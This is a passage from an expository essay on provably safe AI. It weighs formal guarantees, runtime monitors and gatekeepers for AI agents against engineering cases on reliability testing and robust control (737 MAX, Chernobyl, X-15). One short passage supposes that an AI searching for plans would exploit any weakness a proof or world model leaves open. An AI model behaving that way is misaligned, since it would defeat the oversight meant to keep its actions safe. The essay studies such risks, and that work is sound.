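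Evidence from AI agents supports part of Ammann's answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, found that only runtime monitoring had demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover one step or a few. The survey also highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. No approach in the survey combined soundness, completeness, scalability, and a reliable link between the formal terms and their real meaning while keeping the agent useful.

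### What the choice of suitable domains concedes

Ammann recommends the method for grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, and so concedes the critics' main point for any system whose safety depends on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are important.

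Ammann answers that the benefits of narrow applications accumulate. Secure power grids, water supplies and software would leave a hostile person or AI with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, and one process for building guarantees could serve many domains. This is a reasonable case for doing the work, but it falls short of a guarantee for advanced AI, because any use of AI outside those domains would still need some other protection.

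Even the recommended domains are partly open. Ammann accepts models of human behaviour where individual differences average out, as they usually do in demand for electricity. Suppose a million households each have demand that varies by 50% around its average. If the households are independent, their total demand varies by only 0.05%, but if the correlation between any two is just 0.01, the total varies by 5%. Demand becomes correlated when people put the kettle on after the same football match, or when electric cars respond to the same price signal or the same hacker. A bound for the grid therefore has to include a limit on how far people and machines can act together. Setting that limit is more manageable than predicting what any one person will do, but it can't be done with physics alone.

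Recent work has moved towards software. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), which grew out of one about guaranteed safe AI, announced a turn towards AI security. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a study of whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models to many customers at once. It aims to prevent failures such as a breakdown in the separation between customers sharing a chip. ARIA dropped its planned second round on physical systems and now funds Keystone. Hatfield-Dodds thinks better software security would be great but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Other commenters disagree because a stolen AI model can defeat its developer's safety plans.

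### A bet on a lock

One project in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed. Another commenter, who had worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking, and at least three matching locks. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and would-be pickers may study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed and loses if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

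At these odds, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning exceeds about 9%. The taker later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a verified lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win within weeks.

A win by default would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, since apparently nobody has tried to make one. It would be stronger evidence against the expectation that people would soon start building physical demonstrations. When Hatfield-Dodds called the approach vaporware, a defender replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old. The paper is now more than two and a half years old. The proofs about 123 libraries have since shown that the approach is not vaporware for software, but there has been no comparable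 demonstration for physical systems.

The discussion of the terms is more revealing than the likely result. Commenters immediately asked what counts as picking. Would a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and motorised teeth count, or a robot arm that takes the real key from its owner's pocket? A narrow definition leaves out new tools, but one that covers every agent obeying the laws of physics would include an agent with a drill. Omohundro suggests physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that stores the right pattern, so that a picker can't learn the pattern by probing. This reduces what the definition has to cover, much as a chip's design rules do, but somebody still has to decide what the attacker can do.

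### Where the two sides agree and disagree

Much of the argument is about how ambitious to be. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds agree that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a large AI model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so Ammann wants proofs about a model of the world instead. They also agree that natural language is a poor domain for guarantees, that verified software is worth having and that formal methods should be one part of a wider set of safety measures.

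Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about whether anyone can validate a very small bound outside software. Ammann expects conservative modelling to make this possible in well-understood domains, but Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim "risible" and wants to see a demonstration. A second dispute is over what happens when a bound turns out to be wrong, and whether a backup can take over before the harm becomes irreversible.

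Both cases are stronger if the AI searches for plans. Omohundro argues that such an AI will find any weakness that a proof hasn't excluded, so proof is necessary. Critics argue that the same search could find whatever the world model leaves out. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can keep a bound up to date while the system runs. Ammann counts runtime monitoring as a further layer of defence. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but asks why a system with a real guarantee would need it.

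## Can a very small bound be validated?

An engineer will want to check any bound against the real system. In the early 1990s, control engineers worked out what such a check can establish.

### Refuting a model

Robust control needs a model with bounds on its errors, but it had no systematic way to choose them. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, asked the narrower question of whether a given model, with its bounds on both noise and errors in the dynamics, could have produced the recorded data. For a large class of models, a computer can answer this. If the model could not have produced the data, the engineer has to reject it or widen its bounds. An experiment that nobody has tried might still refute a model that passes, so Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term and say that engineers can only invalidate a model. Their test used measurements of a system's response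 at each frequency. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation*, tested models against readings taken one after another, like those in the tank's log.

The test searches for the smallest noise and the smallest error in the dynamics that would explain the data. The result is a lower limit on how wide the bounds must be, but a safety proof requires an upper limit.

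The same reading can also have two explanations. Suppose the tank's departure is 0.4 and the controller signals the equipment to remove half of it. The model predicts 0.2, but the next reading is −0.1. A disturbance of −0.3 would explain the difference, and the model allows disturbances of up to 0.4. But there may have been no disturbance, and the equipment may have removed 0.5 instead of 0.2 because it is 2.5 times as strong as the model assumes.

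The choice of explanation matters if the engineer is considering a bolder controller that tries to remove the whole departure at each step. If a disturbance caused the odd reading, the bolder controller is an improvement, because each new departure consists only of the latest disturbance and |x| never exceeds 0.4, half the old limit. If the equipment is too strong, the bolder controller overshoots by more each time. Starting from 0.4, it takes x to −0.6, 0.9 and then −1.35, which is outside the safe range. The original controller would be safe in both cases.

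Smith and Doyle note that a model whose only uncertainty is noise can't account for this kind of instability, yet the most popular identification methods attribute all the error to noise. In practice, engineers run many experiments to separate noise from other sources of error. For the tank, one more step from a departure of 0.8 would be enough. Equipment that is 2.5 times too strong would take x to −0.2, which no permitted disturbance could do under the original model.

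Accidents sometimes refute a bound. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, released tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the release fell outside the accidents that the risk model had assumed, though it was physically possible. CERN then increased the pressure-relief capacity and reconsidered how fast helium could escape.

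### The rule of three

A record without any failures supports only a modest bound, and the calculation is short. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

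p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means n trials without a failure would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would also depend on which failure rates were plausible before the trials.

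Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends that limit as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the limit is met takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

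Cars have a less demanding target because human drivers crash fairly often. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

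Fleets have grown since then, but developers also keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim about a version of the software only if they used that version. Strictly, every update restarts the count unless someone can argue that it made nothing worse.

The same arithmetic applies to an uncertainty bound. To support the claim that |w| exceeds 0.4 in at most one step in a million, the engineer would need three million steps without |w| exceeding 0.4, about three times the minimum for a conformal bound.

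### Looking for a shortcut

Developers usually fix the bugs they find, so they could try to project how reliable the software will become. Butler and Finelli tried this in 1993 with data on six programs, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They fitted a trend to each program's failure rate as programmers removed bugs, then extended it to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Even if the trend held to that point, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

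The trend flattens in practice because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

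Butler and Finelli did find one favourable case. If a system makes few decisions, and a computer can test each decision quickly, years of operation fit into a short test. They calculated the expected time to the first failure for a system with the same one-in-a-billion requirement, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system decides | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
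| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

This looks promising for a gatekeeper that reviews one plan a day. However, slow systems usually have more to compute, so testing one decision may take minutes. Somebody also has to know the right answer for every test, so testing a gatekeeper requires knowing which plans are harmful.

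Aviation certifiers don't ask for such tests. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) explain in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that for complex designs, manufacturers can base the claim on the thoroughness of their design and checking rather than on statistics. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate at which developers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but agrees that they probably can't in every case.

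### Multiplying redundant parts

Engineers can also test several parts to a modest level and multiply. Suppose three separately written programs each fail on one run in a million, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. The system then fails only if at least two programs fail together. If failures are independent, the chance is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run.

At one run per second, that comes to about one failure in 100 million hours. Each program would need only three million clean runs, or about five weeks of testing.

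The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. Without it, Butler and Finelli estimate that the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. The assumption is often reasonable for physical faults in hardware with separate power supplies and casings, but programmers make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

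Littlewood and Strigini explain why even separate teams would get this result. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one program fail is more likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on one in 10,000. If one language model wrote all the versions, they would probably share even more mistakes.

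Testing whether programs fail independently has the same problem as testing for a very small failure rate, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

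### Starting from prior confidence

The rule of three ignores everything known about a system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that a Bayesian who starts with the same ignorance and sees no failure in t hours would conclude that there is an even chance of a failure within the next t hours. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion hours without a failure, or start with strong beliefs about the system's reliability.

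Manufacturers have reasons for confidence before testing, but hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

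Bishop and colleagues give an example. Assessors are 80% confident that a system fails on at most one mission in 100,000. After 1,000 missions without an accident, they can believe in an accident probability of about one in 10,000 for the next mission. In the worst case, the remaining 20% doubt sits at a failure rate of about one in 1,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused an accident by now, and a much lower one would add little risk. For confidence c and n safe missions, the doubt adds about

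0.37(1 − c)/(cn)

to the claimed rate. If assessors are 99% confident in a rate of one in a billion per flight, 3.7 million safe flights bring the worst-case estimate down to about two in a billion. This is a great improvement on billions of flights, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise suggests that high prior confidence could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible.

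The assessors still have to justify the 99%. They could point to the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that records are usually too short. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessors knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. Each success would have to be a product that met the one-in-a-billion target, which nobody could have confirmed by testing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing list message, Strigini writes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with the newer methods.

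A machine-checked proof seems a better source of prior confidence. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. The proofs about seL4 and the 123 libraries have since made such assurance much more realistic. Those proofs still hold only relative to a model, and Littlewood and Strigini note that errors in a model are harder to allow for in software. A bridge builder can make a bridge stronger than necessary, but software has no clear equivalent of extra strength.

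The test data can also be a problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and many logs don't record which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad find that such data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

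They also describe a problem that any gatekeeper for an AI would share. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed without braking. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, so the record of the monitor's errors depends partly on another model.

### Simulating rare events

Simulation can produce failures that would take centuries to occur naturally. Importance sampling, a common technique, makes dangerous conditions frequent in the simulation and then gives each result less weight to correct for this.

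Suppose the tank's disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the engineer wants the chance that it exceeds 0.5. That chance is about 0.29 in a million. Estimating it to within about 10% by ordinary simulation would take about 350 million draws. The engineer could instead draw disturbances centred on 0.5 and weight each one by its probability density in the real tank divided by its density in the biased simulation. About 600 draws would then give the same precision.

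But both methods calculate the answer for the assumed distribution. If the standard deviation is really 0.12, the chance is about 15 in a million, over fifty times higher. This 20% error, in a number the engineer might have estimated from a few dozen readings, therefore matters more than any precision gained in the simulation. Errors in a model have a larger effect on its estimates of extreme events, so a simulator that is good enough for ordinary driving or weather may be useless for the one case in a million. Validating it for that case requires data about rare events, which the engineer lacked to begin with.

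### When the calculation is the likeliest thing to fail

Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculation puts a risk as low as one in a billion, the chance that the calculation is flawed matters more than its result. For a rough idea of how common serious flaws are, they cite a study of retracted biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000, but the study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if papers in all journals received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher still.

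Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini work through a case from aviation. Assessors are 99% confident that a new aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight. If they are wrong, they are sure that the chance is still no worse than one in 1,000. The most they can say about the next flight is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. As with δ + ε, a smaller claimed figure would barely change the total, but raising confidence in the claim from 99% to 99.9% would lower it tenfold. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on looking for mistakes.

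Ord and colleagues accept that unknown flaws could make the true risk lower as well as higher for ordinary risks, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They also argue that the situation isn't hopeless even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument helps. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. This is the same multiplication as with redundant programs, and it fails in the same way if both arguments rest on one mistaken belief.

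A second argument for a weaker bound can also be useful. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a chance of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If the manufacturer can also show, on separate grounds, that the chance is at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000. Safety analyses often contain the material for such a backup claim, but people have no reason to make one if they treat the main claim as certain.

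All these calculations require an estimate of the probability of a flaw, which is hard to get. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that putting numbers on confidence was difficult, although trying to do so can improve the safety case.

Physicists have made mistakes of this kind in public. Besides the thirty-step argument about the Brookhaven collider, there was a second safety study, in which Wit Busza and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, Busza's team revised the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped judging what level of risk was acceptable. Kent's own paper on errors in risk estimates, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, now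 has a 2015 note correcting one of its probabilities by a factor of two. The correction doesn't affect Kent's argument, but it took years to appear.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how an untested assumption can get through one of the world's most careful certification systems. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings shortly after take-off, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

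The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had assessed the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it and follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The assumptions followed official guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft. Because the classification determines how strict the safety requirements are, an optimistic assumption about pilots also reduced the evidence Boeing had to provide about the equipment.

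Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these simultaneous alarms mattered most, whereas the simulator pilots had one clear problem to solve. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

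On the flight before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. The crew landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, but MCAS had activated several times before they did so. This shows that pilots could recover, which is a much weaker claim than the assumption that they would do so promptly.

Testing could not have confirmed that the aircraft would crash less than once in a billion hours. The assumption about pilots, on which the safety assessment depended, was far easier to check. If one crew in three would have failed to respond in time under realistic alarms, a simulator test with ten crews would have had a 98% chance of producing at least one failure. Such a small test could have refuted the assumption, though it could not have validated a tiny failure rate.

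## What happens to the guarantee when the bound is wrong?

Since testing can't confirm a very small bound, some of the bounds behind safety guarantees will be wrong. How much harm this causes depends on how the system behaves outside those bounds. Control engineers have long studied this question, because every real machine differs somewhat from its model.

### One controller for a whole set of systems

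In robust control, the engineer designs one controller for every system within a stated distance of the nominal model. Suppose the tank keeps any departure until its equipment removes it, and the controller tells the equipment to remove a fraction k at each step. If the equipment is m times as strong as the model assumes, then

x(t+1) = (1 − mk)x(t) + w(t).

Widening the bound on m weakens the guarantee and eventually makes it impossible. With |w| ≤ 0.4, the tank stays safe as long as 1 − mk is between −0.6 and 0.6. An engineer who knows that m is exactly 1 can choose k = 1, and |x| never exceeds 0.4. If m could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, only k = 0.8 works, and the guaranteed limit on |x| rises to 1. If the range is any wider, no value of k works.

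Engineers usually state the distance separately for slow and fast signals. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, explain that a model is often accurate for slow changes but less accurate for fast ones, partly because the modeller leaves out small, quick effects. The set of possible systems is then a band around the nominal model that widens with frequency. The band usually includes some systems that could not be the real one, and the controller has to work for those too.

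The simplest descriptions of the set also assume that the nominal model includes every unstable tendency of the real system. A system with an unmodelled instability is therefore outside the set, however wide the band is. Dahleh and colleagues give other descriptions without this assumption, but the engineer has to know to use them.

### The small-gain theorem

The main tool for checking a whole set at once is the small-gain theorem, which *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) credits to Zames (1966). It divides the system into a known part M, which includes the controller, and an unknown model error Δ. Each feeds its output into the other. The gain of either part, written ‖M‖ or ‖Δ‖, is the most by which it can amplify a signal. If both parts are stable on their own, the whole loop is stable whenever

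‖M‖ × ‖Δ‖ < 1.

A signal that goes once around the loop then comes back smaller, so it eventually dies out.

For the original tank, ‖M‖ is 2, because a constant disturbance moves x by twice its own size. The theorem therefore allows any model error with a gain below 0.5. Suppose an error d makes the controller leave a fraction 0.5 + d of each departure instead of 0.5. If d is 0.5, departures never shrink, and if d is 0.6, they grow by 10% per step, so the limit of 0.5 is exact for errors in this direction.

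Outside the stated distance, the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular system. If d is −1, the error's gain is twice the limit, but the tank is still stable because each departure is half the size of the last and has the opposite sign. However, NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a set of workshop slides, proves that once the permitted errors extend past 1/‖M‖, at least one of them makes the loop unstable. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) describes the test as conservative for one known system but exact for the whole set.

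The proof also constructs an error that causes the instability, so engineers can put it into a detailed simulation and judge whether it is realistic. In one of NASA's examples, a slow controller tolerates errors 3.3 times as large as the engineer assumed. A controller that responds five times faster also looks comfortably stable on the nominal model, so someone who tested only that model would probably choose it. But an error only 0.7 times the assumed size makes the faster controller oscillate.

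### Graceful and abrupt failure

The tank fails gracefully when a disturbance exceeds its bound. The furthest x can move from zero is still twice the largest disturbance, w̄, so exceeding the bound slightly moves x only slightly further. When the disturbance stops, x returns towards zero.

Now consider a system in which departures grow by half at each step unless a controller pushes back with limited strength:

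x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 1.

If x is positive, the strongest correction is u = −1 and the worst disturbance is w̄. The departure does not grow if 1.5x − 1 + w̄ ≤ x. The same holds in the other direction, so the controller can hold the state only while

|x| ≤ 2(1 − w̄).

With w̄ = 0.4, this limit is 1.2. A system at x = 1 is safe, because the controller can bring the next departure down to 0.9 or less. If the disturbance instead stays at 0.6, the limit is 0.8, and the state grows from 1 to 1.1, 1.25, 1.48, 1.81 and then 2.32. Once it passes 2, the controller can't bring it back even if the disturbance stops.

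The difference is just as clear if both systems start at zero and face a constant disturbance. Suppose the second system's controller cancels as much of the departure as it can:

| Constant disturbance | Tank's departure approaches | Unstable system's departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | stays at 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | stays at 0.6 |
| 0.66 | 1.32 | stays at 0.66 |
| 0.67 | 1.34 | grows without limit |

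The unstable system outperforms the tank until it fails completely. An engineer who watched it handle disturbances of up to 0.66 would have no reason, from its behaviour alone, to expect it to fail at 0.67.

Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the text of a 1989 lecture, states the general rule that a system that is unstable without its controller is stable only within some region if the controller has limited strength. A limit on how fast the controller can act has the same effect. Stein simulated the X-29, an American research aircraft that no pilot could fly for long without automatic help. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small commands. Larger commands made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and a very small increase beyond that made the aircraft diverge.

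A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed in 1989 because of unstable oscillations of this kind. Engineers redesigned its control laws, but the aircraft had a second accident in 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded.

Stein's most serious example is the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The operating rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, power fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators raised it to only 200. When steam began to build up, the control system inserted all the available rods at full speed, but they were too few and too slow. Power rose to perhaps 100 times the reactor's rated level.

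Stein acknowledges that this account is simplified, but it has a lesson for any bound on operating conditions. The 700-megawatt limit was only a written rule, and the operators could also switch off circuits that would have shut the reactor down in time.

### Optimal controllers without a margin

A controller can be optimal for its model and still fail if the model is very slightly wrong. Engineers had proved that a linear-quadratic regulator that measures the system's whole state stays stable even if its equipment has only half the expected strength. In practice, a controller often has to estimate the state from a few noisy readings. The optimal design for that case is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that it has no similar guarantee, though many engineers had hoped for one.

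Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. The designer chooses a number q, the penalty on departures relative to control effort, and assumes a value s for the strength of the disturbances relative to sensor noise. Let m again be the equipment's true strength divided by its assumed strength. The loop is unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s).

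Equipment 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable when q and s both equal 1, and equipment just 0.01% stronger is enough when both equal 10,000. Anyone can make the margin as small as they like by choosing q and s.

Raising s means designing for larger disturbances, but here it also leaves less room for error in the equipment's strength, so protecting against one kind of uncertainty increases the danger from another. Doyle concluded that engineers must test the margins of each LQG design. A proof that an AI's plan is optimal within its world model would need the same check, because optimality in one model implies nothing about how the plan would perform in nearby models.

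### Adaptive controllers that seemed to settle

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, but its guarantee can still depend on how accurate the model is. By the end of the 1970s, several designs had proofs of stability. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these proofs relied on a restrictive assumption about how the system responds to very fast signals. The assumption was unrealistic because real machines always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves out.

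Their simple simulated system had one slow response that the controller was designed to handle and a second, much faster one that it was not. The fast response died away quickly and would hardly have mattered to an ordinary controller. But when the researchers added a small oscillating disturbance at a particular frequency, the adaptive system soon became unstable.

At other frequencies, the output settled into a small, steady error and appeared to be under control, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system suddenly became unstable. The setting drifted because the controller changes it in proportion to the product of the error and the measured output. The disturbance affects both, so their product doesn't average out to zero.

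Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance made the system last four times as long. A clean test record would have been misleading because the rule of three assumes the same chance of failure in every trial, and this system moved closer to failure the longer it ran.

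Rohrs and colleagues advised against using these algorithms unless engineers had another way to keep the system stable, such as a known stable backup. Their results started a long argument and much useful work. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested that a controller could stop adapting when its signals contained too little information, or in short, "don't fit a model to bad data." Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later solved the problem in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear systems whose whole state the controller can measure. Their method keeps the adjustable settings within fixed limits. The measurement condition matters because Doyle's counterexample also concerned a system whose state the controller could not fully measure.

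### The X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, an American X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The system, the MH-96, kept its gain (the strength of its corrections) as high as it could by raising the gain until it detected signs of oscillation and then lowering it. The system had performed very well on earlier flights, and pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s without it.

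*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes how the flight went wrong. About a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began producing electric arcs. Managers had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions because they did not consider it critical to the flight. The arcing disrupted the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, and Adams lost reliable control. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin.

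The aircraft came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that, the aircraft started to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the forces from these oscillations. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Switching the system off, as the procedure required, would probably have prevented the oscillations, but Adams was dealing with several malfunctions at once.

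The MH-96 therefore made recovery much harder once the aircraft was outside its normal conditions, though it didn't start the accident. Like the controller limited to |u| ≤ 1, it was already applying as much control as its equipment allowed.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. Their detailed simulation represented the electrical fault as one control surface losing 80% of its effectiveness. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off course, spun and dived, much as the real one had. It completed the flight with a new controller, which they call "provably correct". They concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers.

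The simulation is good evidence that adaptive control had improved, but the researchers simulated only a loss of effectiveness in the control surfaces, which the new controller's mathematical model explicitly includes. Barshi and colleagues describe a more complicated failure that involved intermittent electrical power, misleading instruments and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. A proof that the controller can handle one fault doesn't show that it could have handled all of these together.

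### Why a wider bound costs performance

These failures are an argument for large margins, but Stein explains why engineers can't have large margins everywhere. At each frequency, let S be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.1 means that the controller removes 90% of the effect, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. For linear feedback loops, under mild conditions, the American engineer Hendrik Bode's work leads to a kind of conservation law:

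∫ ln S(ω) dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …), over all frequencies ω from zero upwards.

The numbers p₁, p₂ and so on are the rates at which the system's unstable tendencies grow without control. The quantity ln S is negative at frequencies where the controller helps and positive where it makes things worse. If the system has no unstable tendencies, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable system, the deterioration must exceed the improvement.

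Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the engineer could spread it thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies, but this would require a model that is accurate at all of them, and every model becomes inaccurate at some frequency. The dirt therefore has to go where the model is still reliable. A large S also means that a small error in the model could make the loop unstable.

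For the X-29, the unstable growth rate was p = 6 per second, so an uncontrolled departure would double in about an eighth of a second. The model and equipment were reliable up to about A = 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to B = 3. The smallest possible peak in S is then

exp((πp + B)/A) ≈ 1.7.

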